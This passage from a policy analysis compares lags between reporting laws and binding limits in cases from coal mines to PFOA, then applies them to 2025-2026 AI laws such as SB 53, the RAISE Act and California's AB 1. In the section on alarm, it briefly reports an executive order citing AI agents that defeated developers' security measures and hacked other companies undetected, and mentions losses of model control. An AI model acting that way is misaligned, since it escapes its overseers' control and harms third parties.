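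The main difficulty in judging how much a planned next step achieves by itself is that lawmakers who write one into a reporting law usually already want to take it. The EU announced a price on ships' emissions because many of its leaders favoured one, while Congress wrote into the 1910 act that the Bureau was not to supervise mines. The same politics shaped both the wording of each law and what happened next, so two cases aren't enough to separate the effect of the plan from the effect of the political support behind it.

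## How often, how fast and why: the cases compared

When lawmakers followed a reporting duty with a limit, they typically adopted the limit about five years later. The gap ranged from 20 months for auditors' consulting work to 42 years for coal mines. It is much harder to say how often a limit follows, since these cases are well known partly for having led to one. The reports seem to have influenced what the limits covered more than when lawmakers adopted them.

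### The lags side by side

The table gives the lags in years and lists the cases from shortest to longest adoption lag. Where an older, broader law also required reports, the lag is counted from the newer, narrower requirement. The last two cases have no adoption lag, because the FDA banned ephedra before Congress required supplement makers to report, and the IMO has not yet adopted its limit. A dash means a date is missing or the case has no recorded rollback.

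| Case | Reporting began | First binding rule | Adoption lag | Data-to-rule lag | Compliance lag | Trigger event | Power to set limits already? | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors' consulting (US) | Nov 2000 | Jul 2002 | 1.7 | 1.4 | – | Enron, 2001 | Yes | – |
| Ozone-depleting gases (UN) | Mar 1985 | Sep 1987 | 2.5 | Negative | 4.3 | Ozone hole, 1985, perhaps | No | – |
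| Foreign bribes (US) | Jan 1974 | Dec 1977 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 3.9 | Watergate and Lockheed | No | Enforcement narrowed, 2025 |
| Medicines (UK) | 1964 | 1968 | 4 | – | 7 | Thalidomide, 1961 | No | – |
| Toxic air emissions (US) | Oct 1986 | Nov 1990 | 4.1 | 1.6 to 1.8 | 6.9 | Bhopal, 1984 | Yes, but hard to use | – |
| Investment companies (US) | Aug 1935 | Aug 1940 | 5 | 2.2 | Just over 5 | None recent | No | – |
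| Greenhouse gases (UN) | May 1992 | Dec 1997 | 5.6 | 3.3 | 15.7 | None | No | No treaty limits after 2020 |
| Ships' emissions (EU) | Apr 2015 | May 2023 | 8 | 3.8 | 8.7 | None | No | Slower cuts proposed, 2026 |
| PFOA in tap water (US) | May 2012 | Apr 2024 | 12 | 8.3 | 16.9 (due 2029) | Local contamination | Yes | Later deadlines proposed |
| Power plants' carbon dioxide (US) | Nov 1990 | 2015 | About 25 | About 20 | – | Court ruling, 2007 | Disputed until 2007 | Most limits repealed, 2026 |
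| Coal mines (US) | May 1910 | Jul 1952 | 42.2 | About 41 | About 42 | West Frankfort, 1951 | No | – |
| Ephedra supplements (US) | No duty until 2006 | Feb 2004 | – | About 11 | – | Athlete's death, 2003 | Yes, but hard to use | – |
| Ships' emissions (IMO) | Oct 2016 | None yet | Over 10 so far | – | At least 13 expected | None | No | – |

The table omits the Community Reinvestment Act because it set no minimum amount of lending, and the IMO's 2021 design standard because it doesn't limit the fuel use that ships report.

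Seven of the eleven adoption lags are under six years, and the median is five years. The median depends a good deal on the starting points chosen. If the three company-finance lags are measured from the general securities laws, and the PFOA lag from the 1996 drinking-water law, the median rises to eight years and the longest lag to 68 years.

Lawmakers and agencies usually moved faster once they had figures. The median time from data to binding rule was a little over three years, and it was between 1 and 2.5 years for toxic emissions, bribes, investment companies and auditors.

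In the nine cases with both an adoption lag and a compliance lag, the median is five years to adoption and seven to compliance, but the gap between adoption and compliance varies widely. Kyoto's limits started ten years after governments adopted them, and water suppliers have five years to meet the PFOA standard. The gap was about three years for British medicines and American toxic emissions, and nearly two for ozone-depleting gases. It was under a year for bribes, investment companies, European shipping and coal mines.

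The short gaps are fairly easy to explain. A company can stop paying bribes on the day a ban takes effect, whereas a water supplier may have to build a treatment plant. Coal mines already had federal inspectors, and shipping companies were already filing verified reports. The last firms required to comply may also have much longer to do so than the first, almost 17 years for some toxic air emissions.

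Regulators with existing authority did not always act quickly. American regulators could already set limits on auditors' consulting, toxic air emissions, PFOA and ephedra, but in two of these cases binding limits came more than eight years after the first data, and in the other two Congress passed a new law anyway. For toxic emissions, PFOA and ephedra, regulators first had to meet a difficult condition, such as proving that a supplement posed an unreasonable risk. FDA could restrict medicines more easily, and it limited ephedrine in medicines before it acted on supplements. Authority seems to speed up regulation mainly when the agency can act on the kind of evidence that reports provide.

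In five of the cases, governments have let limits lapse, weakened them or proposed to weaken them. Reporting has mostly continued, though American greenhouse gas reporting is the main exception.

### How often a limit follows

Each of the seven histories includes at least one limit that came after reporting, but the way people choose cases could produce that result even if limits were rare. Suppose legislatures pass 100 reporting laws and limits follow ten of them. A historian looking for interesting cases might study eight of those ten and two of the other 90, and would find that limits followed 80 percent of the laws studied.

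The rate also depends on what one counts. American drinking-water monitoring is a success when counted as one law, because EPA set limits, but the rate per monitored chemical is about 1.5 percent. FDA's reporting system has led to many restrictions on drugs, but manufacturers withdrew for safety reasons only about 1 percent of the new drugs approved from 2001 to 2010. These low rates come from complete lists, so they don't suffer from the historian's bias. But they don't measure how often reporting laws lead to regulation, since many of the listed chemicals and drugs probably needed no limit.

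Unfinished cases also distort the comparison, by making limits look both rarer and quicker than they are. Suppose a limit follows every reporting law, and the lag is equally likely to be any whole number of years from one to fifteen. The average lag is then eight years. But by 2026, only 40 percent of the reporting laws passed in 2020 would have led to a limit, and the average lag for those would be three and a half years. The IMO's fuel reports may be an unfinished case, since a limit could still follow.

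The broadest study of disclosure policies in these histories is *Full Disclosure*, the 2007 book that opens with *Governance by Transparency*. Fung and colleagues wrote that they had found almost no earlier research comparing such policies across fields. They studied eighteen policies, fifteen American and three international. They also searched the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of American federal rules, for final rules from 1996 to 2005 that required disclosure for a specific policy purpose, and found 133. Almost a quarter concerned company finance, about 23 percent consumer products, about 15 percent food, about 15 percent drugs and about 7 percent the environment.

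The 133 rules show how common disclosure had become, but many only adjusted an existing scheme, so they can't be counted as 133 separate attempts to regulate something. A 1997 rule, for example, changed the standard serving sizes on food labels. Fung and colleagues did not count how many of the rules led to limits, but at least one did. In 2003 FDA required food labels to list trans fats, which contribute to heart disease, and in 2015 it told manufacturers to stop using the oils that were the main artificial source of these fats.

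Fung and colleagues measured whether disclosure lasted and improved. They called a policy sustainable if, over time, it covered more of the problem, produced more accurate information and gained more users. Company accounts, mortgage lending reports and school report cards improved in all three respects. Toxic release reports, nutrition labels and campaign finance reports improved in some of them, and union accounts and workplace hazard reports hardly improved.

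In a 2004 paper, Fung and colleagues, joined by Elena Fagotto, asked whether eight of the American policies changed people's choices in ways that served each policy's purpose. Los Angeles County's restaurant grades did well on this test. From 1997, restaurants there had to display the A, B or C they received from a hygiene inspector. Restaurants with high grades gained revenue, those with a C lost it, and fewer people went to hospital with foodborne illnesses.

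Neither test measures escalation, because a policy could pass both without any limit following, or fail both and still help get a limit adopted. To measure escalation, researchers would have to list reporting laws as legislatures passed them, follow each for the same number of years, and record which activities became subject to a limit. They would also need a comparison group of similar activities that nobody had to report.

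The book's one general observation about the order of events is that governments often choose disclosure as a first, tentative response to a new problem. One of its examples is a rule requiring car makers to report consumer complaints, which it places several years before the Firestone tyre deaths became national news. But the book's own list dates the rule to 2002, after the scandal. A 1999 rule on rollover warnings in the same list would have been a better example.

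### What the reports contributed

When disclosure reveals an alarming new total, it can put binding regulation on the political agenda. This happened most clearly with toxic emissions and foreign bribes, where Congress passed binding rules within 21 months of the first figures. In both cases, the public could see both the total and how little the law did about it.

Disclosure's effect may wear off. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* notes that the success stories about the Toxics Release Inventory all date from soon after its creation, and suggests that disclosure may work best when the information is new. American power plants reported their carbon dioxide emissions for about two decades before EPA limited them, which fits this pattern.

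Even a shocking estimate of harm may not lead to regulation. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, an American scientific advisory body, reported that hospital errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 patients a year, and recommended that hospitals disclose serious errors. Associations of doctors and hospitals opposed reports that would name individual hospitals. Large employers, which buy much of the country's health insurance, could have been powerful supporters of disclosure, but Fung and colleagues found that they instead set up their own groups to change hospital practices. The estimate therefore did not lead even to a national reporting system, let alone a binding limit.

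Reports can also supply a baseline for calculating a limit, as they did for Kyoto and for European shipping. Without those figures, regulators would have taken longer to apply the limits, but a baseline does not give anyone a reason to want a limit. The IMO has had fuel reports since 2019 and still has no agreement, and governments limited CFCs before they had official reports.

The reports matter more when an agency has to justify a limit in court, because it then needs a legal record. EPA's PFOA standard, for instance, depended on the water suppliers' test results. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* concludes that disclosure works best when it supports other laws, and finds little evidence that it changes behaviour through public opinion or share prices. For example, the share prices of companies that reported toxic releases fell at first but soon recovered. The article also warns that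 agencies often keep the reports in a separate programme, where officials working on related rules can't easily use them.

Requiring evidence can also keep regulators from setting a limit, as it did for many chemicals in drinking water and for FDA's first proposed limits on ephedra. When the law requires good data before regulators can act, the firms that hold the data have less reason to collect it well.

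Fung and colleagues say that organised users have kept some disclosure policies from decaying. These users are less dependable as supporters of limits, because they often want only better reports. Pension funds and analysts pressed for fuller company accounts for decades without asking Congress to restrict what companies did. Washington State's register of sex offenders is another example. The people on it had almost no political influence, and frightened residents wanted more protection. Fung and colleagues report that the state expanded the scheme repeatedly between 1994 and 2005, but the changes they list all concern reporting and notification, such as requiring hotels to warn other guests. Environmental groups did use the toxics data to demand limits, but they had wanted them from the start.

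Firms that expect to gain from a rule may matter more than the people who read the reports. Investment companies helped write the law that regulates them, and American CFC makers had reason to want limits on their European competitors. Fung and colleagues describe similar behaviour over disclosure rules. Companies that had already reduced their use of toxic chemicals pushed for exempt industries to report too, and large food companies wanted labelling extended to other parts of the food trade. Reporting can divide an industry in this way by showing which firms already do well, but American CFC makers had reason to want limits before any reports existed.

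Disclosures that exposed wrongdoing led to some of the quickest limits, including those on bribes, investment companies and auditors. A ban is also easier to write when the reports reveal conduct that few people will defend. But in all three cases, officials had asked for the information because they already distrusted the practice.

### Whether disasters did the work

A rival explanation is that disasters and scandals cause limits, and reports affect only the details. A disaster or scandal came before the limit in seven of the twelve completed cases, counting the ozone hole. The median adoption lag is about four years for those seven cases and eight for the rest, which is the direction the explanation predicts. This is weak evidence because there are so few cases, and coal mines, which had the longest lag of all, are in the group with the shorter median.

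Disasters have also led to limits without any reporting duty, as the Elixir Sulfanilamide poisonings did within about a year. In the cases compared here, reported figures alone never led to a limit that quickly.

But a disaster does not determine what kind of law follows. Fung and colleagues say that Bhopal, deaths from microbes in drinking water and the rollover crashes triggered new disclosure laws. They think legislators often write such laws in a hurry and neglect them once the crisis is over. Congress created a research bureau after the Monongah explosion and passed enforceable rules after the West Frankfort explosion, although Monongah killed three times as many miners. The powers of both Congress and the Bureau of Mines had grown between the two explosions.

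Disasters explain the timing of many limits better than reports do, but reports had more effect on what the limits required. For example, the coal-dust rule of 1952 and the 2002 limit on auditors' consulting were both based on information already on file before the event that prompted the law.

Five limits did not follow a recent disaster: those on investment companies, greenhouse gases under Kyoto, European shipping, PFOA and power plants. Most of these concern harms that build up slowly or are invisible. No single event would have revealed how many water systems contained PFOA, so testing was probably the only way to find out. Reports may matter most for such harms, but the limits also take longer, perhaps because lawmakers can keep postponing them.

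### Whether disclosure delays limits

Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that disclosure is so easy politically that it draws lawmakers away from better measures. Failure does not seem to deter them. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar 2014) compares disclosure with President Kennedy, who found after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion that the worse he did, the more popular he became. If that is right, evidence that a reporting law has failed will lead to more reporting requirements rather than a binding limit.

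Some of their critics accept this part of the argument. Richard Craswell, another law professor, writes in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures* that he agrees with roughly 85 percent of what they say, including that disclosure sometimes gives lawmakers "a convenient excuse". Willis, replying in The Regulatory Review, treats weak disclosure as a symptom of the failure to regulate markets. On that view, abolishing the disclosure rule would not lead to a binding limit, because lawmakers did not want one.

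The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* objects that Ben-Shahar and Schneider treat all disclosure too much alike. Its example is a law passed after the 2008 financial crisis that made the largest financial institutions report to the Federal Reserve. These reports go to a regulator that can act on them, so they are less likely than consumer labels to be an alternative to regulation.

The histories include six occasions on which negotiators or lawmakers considered a limit and settled for reporting, in one case with some mild restrictions:

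| Occasion | Limit considered | Reporting adopted | Time until a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US securities law, 1933 | Federal approval of new securities | Company disclosure | No general approval power since |
| Vienna Convention, 1985 | Ban on CFCs in most spray cans, or a cap on production capacity | Exchange of information | 2.5 years |
| UN climate convention, 1992 | Firm emissions target | National inventories | 5.6 years |
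| US car rollovers, 2000 | Safer vehicle design | Star ratings | 5 years, to the order for a standard |
| US auditors, 2000 | Tight restrictions on consulting | Publication of fees, with milder restrictions | 1.7 years |
| EU shipping, 2013 | Carbon price or similar measure | Emissions reports | About 10 years |

Reporting did take the place of a limit, but in five of the six cases a limit came later anyway, so both expectations are partly right. The table does not show that reporting caused the delay. It did so only if the limit would have passed without the easier alternative, and in most of these cases it probably would not have. The United States refused a firm climate target in 1992, and the negotiators in Vienna were deadlocked. The 1933 law is the most likely exception, because the Senate had already passed the stricter bill.

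Experiments can test part of the argument more directly by offering people a mild measure and asking whether they still want a strong one. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, did this with voters, environmental activists and government officials. Descriptions of fairly modest environmental programmes, in which companies voluntarily restrained their own behaviour, made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

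*Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) reports a similar result from six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking. The mild measure was a green-energy default, which signs households up for renewable electricity unless they opt out. Far fewer people supported a carbon tax when the default was also available. The researchers suspected that the default offered a quick fix at little cost.

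The effect disappeared when people learned how little the default would achieve, according to Carnegie Mellon University's summary of the research. It also disappeared when they learned that the government could use the tax revenue to cut other taxes. Learning of the default's small impact did not make people less willing to support it, so they came to favour both measures.

Later studies disagree about how generally voluntary action by companies weakens public support for regulation. A 2021 study by Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer, listed on the Swiss research project page *Voluntary corporate environmental initiatives* (NRP 73), found that voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure to regulate companies' conduct abroad. But *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* reports two studies in which a company's announcement that it would change its practices could raise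 support for a law requiring the change. The effect depended on people's politics. Support may rise because the announcement persuades people that there is a problem to solve.

*Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) calls the existing results contradictory. In one study it describes, voluntary action by an entire industry reduced support for a complete ban on a class of insecticides. In another, commitments by individual firms moderately increased support for regulation. The two results may be compatible, because people might think that an industry acting together has solved the problem, but that one firm acting alone shows the others could do more.

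Public opinion may also respond less to bad corporate behaviour than supporters of disclosure hope. In *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, Kolcava (2022) ran a survey experiment with 2,112 people on whether they hold companies to account for shallow environmental promises, and concluded that short-term changes in support for regulation are unlikely to keep companies' conduct in check. This counts against the idea that a damaging report will lead to a limit by angering the public.

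*Private Politics and Public Regulation*, by Egorov and Harstad, gives another reason to expect delay. In its economic model of how companies, activists and a regulator respond to one another over time, the government saves administrative costs when companies can regulate themselves, but the problem takes longer to resolve.

All this research concerns voluntary action or nudges, so it applies to mandatory reporting only by analogy. A reporting law covers a whole industry, and voluntary programmes reduced support for regulation most when they did the same. But a reporting law also produces figures that can show how little has changed, and roughly that information restored support for the carbon tax. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether anyone reads the figures and publicises them. The experiments also measured what people said they wanted soon after reading about a policy,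 so they can't show whether a legislature would pass a limit five years later.

A delay in regulation would matter less if disclosure itself reduced the harm. Reported toxic releases fell by 58 percent between 1988 and 2005, according to EPA. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* attributes most of the apparent improvement to changes on paper, such as sending waste to other firms, and cites early studies in which actual releases were up to two and a half times the reported amounts. Fung and colleagues accept that some of the reductions existed only on paper but think that total releases did fall. The later part of the decline is also poor evidence that disclosure alone reduced releases, because limits on toxic air emissions were taking effect from 1993.

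## What the record implies for AI reporting laws if time is short

In September 2025 California passed SB 53, the first American reporting law for developers of the most advanced AI models. If a binding rule followed after five years, the median adoption lag in the earlier cases, it would come in September 2030. If timelines are short, AI could match human experts in most work before then. Lawmakers have moved faster on audits, which Illinois required ten months after SB 53. But none of these state laws yet requires a model to meet a safety standard before release.

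### The AI laws so far

Disclosure was partly a fallback in California, because the legislature had already passed a stricter 2024 bill, SB 1047. Its main provisions, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety, submit to annual outside audits and keep the ability to shut a model down promptly. The shutdown requirement would have counted as a binding rule, since a developer that couldn't switch off its model would have broken the law whatever it reported.

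Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that the bill would apply strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in high-risk settings. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and they published their report in June 2025. About three weeks later, State Senator Scott Wiener, who was behind SB 1047, expanded a smaller bill. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presents the expanded bill as a way to turn companies' voluntary promises into law. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lawmakers traded away safety and liability provisions in that bill after the industry lobbied against them.

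The table sorts the measures by date:

| Date | Measure | What it asks of AI developers | Type of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed September 2025, in force January 2026 | California's SB 53 | Publish a safety plan and follow it; report critical safety incidents | Disclosure, plus a procedural duty to follow the plan |
| Signed July 2026, in force January 2027 | Illinois's SB 315 | Similar reporting; annual independent audits from 2028 | Disclosure and procedural duty |
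| Signed 9 September 2026 | California's SB 813 | Nothing, but the state will approve auditors that developers may use | Voluntary |
| Signed 9 September 2026 | California's AB 1405 | Nothing, but their auditors must register from January 2029 | Duty on auditors only |
| 18 September 2026 | California's Executive Order N-9-26 | Nothing, but state agencies must speed up the audit laws and propose stronger ones | Duty on state agencies only |
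| 29 September 2026 | White House accord | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | Voluntary |
| In force January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety plan; report critical safety incidents | Disclosure |

SB 53 requires a developer to "comply with" its plan, in the words of a California Assembly analysis, but the developer writes the plan, so the duty is only as strict as the developer makes it. The RAISE Act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California allows 15 days. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers.

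The reports required by SB 53 had little to do with the Illinois law, even though it followed SB 53 by only ten months. SB 53 had been in force for only about six months when Illinois acted, and Illinois created its reporting and audit duties together. Compulsory audits had also been proposed earlier, in SB 1047, and Bommasani and colleagues noted in June 2025, before SB 53 passed, that legislators in Illinois and New York were considering bills with annual third-party audits. SB 53 probably helped more as a model for the wording. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that it inspired the frameworks in Illinois and New York.

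Moses points out that California's SB 813 does not require AI developers to hire a state-approved auditor. A developer that does hire one gains some legal benefit if someone later sues over harm from its AI, because the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the developer's liability.

Six companies signed the White House accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the accord as "morally binding", which in practice means no court will enforce it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord now has deadlines. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), reports that the companies agreed to form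 internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

California is now considering binding rules for AI companies. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises recommendations that the state published on 18 November 2026. Under these recommendations, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and could order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. So far, these are only proposals.

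### How soon a limit might come

A rough estimate of the odds assumes that half of all reporting regimes lead to a limit within *m* years and that the chance of a limit is the same every year. The share with a limit after *t* years is then 1 − 2^(−t/m). If *m* is five, about 13 percent of the regimes that still lack a limit gain one each year, so half have one after five years and three quarters after ten.

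The table uses a median of five years, taken from the comparison of cases, and a slower median of 12 years, which is how long PFOA took. The last two columns assume instead that half of all reporting regimes never lead to a limit. That proportion is invented, because nobody has measured the real figure.

| Years after the reporting law | Median 5 years | Median 12 years | Median 5, half never | Median 12, half never |
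|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 11% | 12% | 5% |
| 5 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 13% |
| 15 | 88% | 58% | 44% | 29% |

A constant yearly chance of adoption is unrealistic. The chance is low in the first year or two, because legislators have just voted on the subject, agencies are still designing forms and there is little data to react to. It jumps after a scandal or a change of government and falls again when attention moves elsewhere. With a median of five years, the formula predicts that two or three of the eleven adoption lags would be under two years and at most one would be over twenty. Only one was under two years, and two were over twenty. Eleven cases can't establish much, but they suggest that very quick adoption is less common, and very slow adoption more common, than the formula predicts.

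The formula also leaves out current events, so it gives California the same chance in 2027 as in any other year, even though a new governor has promised to act and a bill is already before the legislature. California's real chance that year is probably well above 13 percent.

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, according to *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Counted from SB 53, only about half of the eleven historical adoption lags would lead to a limit by then. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation, by which time nine of the lags would have led to a limit.

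There can also be a delay between adopting a limit and applying it. The median compliance lag in the earlier cases was seven years, which would put compliance with an AI limit in 2032. Some AI rules could work much faster, because a company can hold back a model on the day a ban takes effect, just as it can stop paying bribes. A standard that relies on outside testing would be slower, because someone has to define the tests and train the people who run them. California's register of auditors isn't due until 2029.

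### Evidence first

Bommasani and colleagues make the fullest case for starting with reports. They argue that AI companies reveal too little about their data, security and testing for outsiders to judge the risks, and that lawmakers should therefore adopt policies that generate evidence. They recommend publication requirements, outside evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harms after release. They also count simulations, modelling and historical comparison as evidence, so they don't ask lawmakers to wait until people are hurt.

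Lawmakers face what Ziosi and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench a policy that doesn't work, but waiting may leave the public exposed. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, supports disclosure for a related reason. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

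The earlier cases support this view. The SEC's study of investment trusts showed Congress which practices to restrict, and EPA could hardly have set a PFOA standard without national test results. But the evidence took time to collect. Factories' first reports to the toxics inventory weren't due until more than 20 months after Congress created it, and PFOA testing ended more than three and a half years after EPA ordered it.

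AI evidence also goes out of date faster. Toluene was as toxic in 1993 as in 1987, so EPA could use old figures to write a new rule. Regulators may learn little from a safety test of a 2025 model about the model that replaces it a year later. If AI changes too quickly for detailed rules, regulators also don't have time to study the results for eight years, as EPA did with PFOA.

SB 53's first year is a small test of the approach, and the results are not encouraging. The incidents that alarmed California's government in 2026 seem to have become public mostly because companies chose to disclose them. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026) says it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents, including an attack involving OpenAI and Hugging Face (a site where developers share AI models), met the reporting threshold.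 Bauer-Kahan is promoting a stronger law and has reason to stress SB 53's gaps. But Newsom's executive order also asked officials to consider widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover recent losses of control, although Wiener's July 2025 summary of SB 53 had listed "loss of model control" as an example of what companies would have to report.

SB 53 is still useful. It has given the state a place where reports can be sent, and amending a definition is easier than passing a whole law. Bommasani and colleagues also recommended voluntary and independent sources of information alongside company reports, so they could reasonably say that California has tried only part of their programme.

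### Years or decades

Before any of these laws existed, Mary Graham, who wrote *Full Disclosure* with Fung and Weil, responded in *Disclosure Dilemmas* to voluntary commitments that seven AI companies had made to President Biden. She warned that requiring public information in ways that make products safer can take "years or decades".

Her estimate concerns how long disclosure takes to make products safer, which may happen without a limit. It fits the slower histories well. American companies reported to the SEC for about forty years before an authoritative body existed to set accounting standards, and enforceable federal mine safety rules came 42 years after the Bureau of Mines was founded. But Congress banned foreign bribes within four years of the SEC's disclosure programme, and Los Angeles restaurant grades seem to have reduced foodborne illness without any new limit.

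Graham argues that disclosure rules succeed mainly because somebody keeps using the information and demands that it improve. Investors and accountants did this for company reports. It is less obvious who would do it for AI safety plans, which most chatbot users will never read. Insurers and large corporate customers have money at stake and might do it, but they may care more about errors and data leaks than about a model that helps someone make a weapon. Graham also recommends building regular monitoring, updates and enforcement into the rules from the start, which is more urgent if time is short.

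### Whether alarm will speed things up

Some people expect AI incidents to force lawmakers to act sooner than the averages imply. Such a case seems to have begun in the autumn of 2026. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites apparent attempts to use AI to create biological weapons. It also cites AI agents that defeated their developers' security measures and hacked other companies, sometimes undetected for months. Kuang writes in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) that alarm over these incidents led Newsom to revive parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

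Officials then worked quickly. The recommendations appeared two months after the order. The next day, Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reported that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, had promised to move fast on legislation in January. On 7 December, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act.

Limits came sooner when they followed a disaster or scandal, after a median of about four years instead of eight. The bribery ban shows that this can happen without any deaths. But alarm doesn't reliably predict what lawmakers will do. The explosions at Dawson and Mather killed hundreds of miners without producing a federal safety law, and Bhopal and the rollover crashes led first to more disclosure.

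AB 1 contains some of that too. It would cut the deadline for reporting an incident to 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk. It goes further in other ways:

| Provision of AB 1 | Type of duty |
|---|---|
| Faster reports covering more kinds of incident | Disclosure |
| Assessment of catastrophic risk before a model's internal use and release | Procedural |
| State-assigned evaluators inside companies that spend over $100 million a year on frontier AI research | Procedural |
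| Power for the state's emergency services office to issue emergency orders | Authority to impose a limit |

An assessment before release is a safety standard only if the law forbids releasing a model that fails it. The emergency power would be the largest change, but it would not limit anything until the office used it.

If California adopted the governor's proposed baseline standards during 2027, the adoption lag would be about two years, one of the shortest on record. The rules might still take effect later than their supporters want. According to Moses, California laws usually start the following January, in this case 2028, unless two thirds of legislators vote for an urgency clause or the state uses another route such as the budget.

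The limit would clearly have followed disclosure, but the evidence that disclosure caused it would be weak. SB 1047 included the shutdown requirement and the audits before SB 53 existed, and the incidents became public largely without SB 53.

### What could stall it

The federal government could slow the states down. Moses expects any binding requirement to face federal resistance, and notes that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws, among others. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Congress has been less hostile to state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision that would have barred states from regulating AI.

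The earlier histories contain no close parallel to a federal campaign against state reporting laws. In the best-documented cases, Congress followed the states. More than 30 states had chemical right-to-know laws before the federal one, and EPA took its first list of toxic chemicals from New Jersey and Maryland. Legal doubt can delay regulation for years, as it did for federal mine safety rules and limits on toxic air pollutants. A hostile administration can also undo a rule already in force, as the recent repeal of American greenhouse gas limits shows.

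The accord may weaken demand for a law. In experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, voluntary programmes reduced support for strict rules most when every company in an industry took part, and the accord covers six of the largest American AI companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments to controls, audits and board oversight that closely resemble what a cautious law might require. These commitments could also help the case for a law, because companies that have hired auditors will find it harder to argue that compulsory audits are impossible. Car makers similarly found it harder to oppose a rollover standard after they had begun to install stability control.

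Some of the companies also want federal rules. OpenAI supported both of California's audit laws and asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, according to Xinhua. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the two laws because they would add a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing. These positions are close, since a single national law would suit a company that dislikes following several state ones. Investment companies had similar reasons in 1940, and their support helped the bill pass. The effect on AI safety depends largely on whether a federal law sets a minimum that states can exceed or replaces their rules with milder ones.

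Weak disclosures are the other common worry. Moses complains that companies' risk reports consistently underestimate threats and leave out important incidents. Poor reports can delay a limit. FDA withdrew its first proposed dose limit for ephedra after GAO found that it rested on 13 badly documented cases. But when a reporting law visibly fails, people can use the failure to argue for stronger rules. When drug companies' own progress reports showed that they had not started most of the studies they had promised, reformers used the figures to win enforceable deadlines. Bauer-Kahan is making the same kind of argument about SB 53.

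### Design choices that could shorten the wait

The earlier cases suggest that the agency receiving the reports should have some power to act on them before an emergency. The FDA had that power over ephedrine in medicines but not in supplements. California's emergency services office receives incident reports under SB 53, but the state apparently has no shutdown power, since there are proposals to give it one. The nearest precedent for such a power is the 1952 mining law, which let federal inspectors order miners out when the miners faced imminent danger.

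The conditions attached to such a power matter as much as the power itself. The FDA could remove a supplement that posed an "unreasonable risk", yet it took almost seven years from its first proposal to ban ephedra. If California had to prove that a model would probably cause a catastrophe before shutting it down, it might never be able to act in time. Bommasani and colleagues suggest first checking what existing agencies can do about the harms that reports reveal, which would at least be quicker than creating a new regulator.

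A law can also specify the next step in advance, as the EU did for ships. The AI laws schedule audits but no limits. Legislators could set a date on which a safety standard takes effect unless they vote to cancel it, so that companies would no longer benefit from delay. It would be hard, though, to write a standard for models that don't exist yet.

The 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments offer one way around this. Congress couldn't say what level of emissions was safe, so it told EPA to make every existing plant match the average of the best 12 percent. An AI law could similarly require each developer to match the best safety testing or security in the industry, and the standard would rise as the leaders improved. This approach would suit AI less well because there are so few frontier developers that the best 12 percent might be a single company, whose precautions might still be inadequate. A company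 that knew its practices would become the legal minimum for everyone might also improve them more slowly, or faster if it wanted to burden its rivals.

Reports are more useful to regulators when they can be compared or added up. The toxics inventory gave Congress a national total in pounds, and the EU needed little further work to bill shipping companies based on their reports. Nobody can add up safety plans that each company has written in its own terms. According to Ziosi and colleagues, early choices about how much detail these plans must include and how the state sorts incident reports will shape the system for years. A modest start would be a common format for incident reports, with fields for the model, the kind of failure, the time it took to notice and the harm done.

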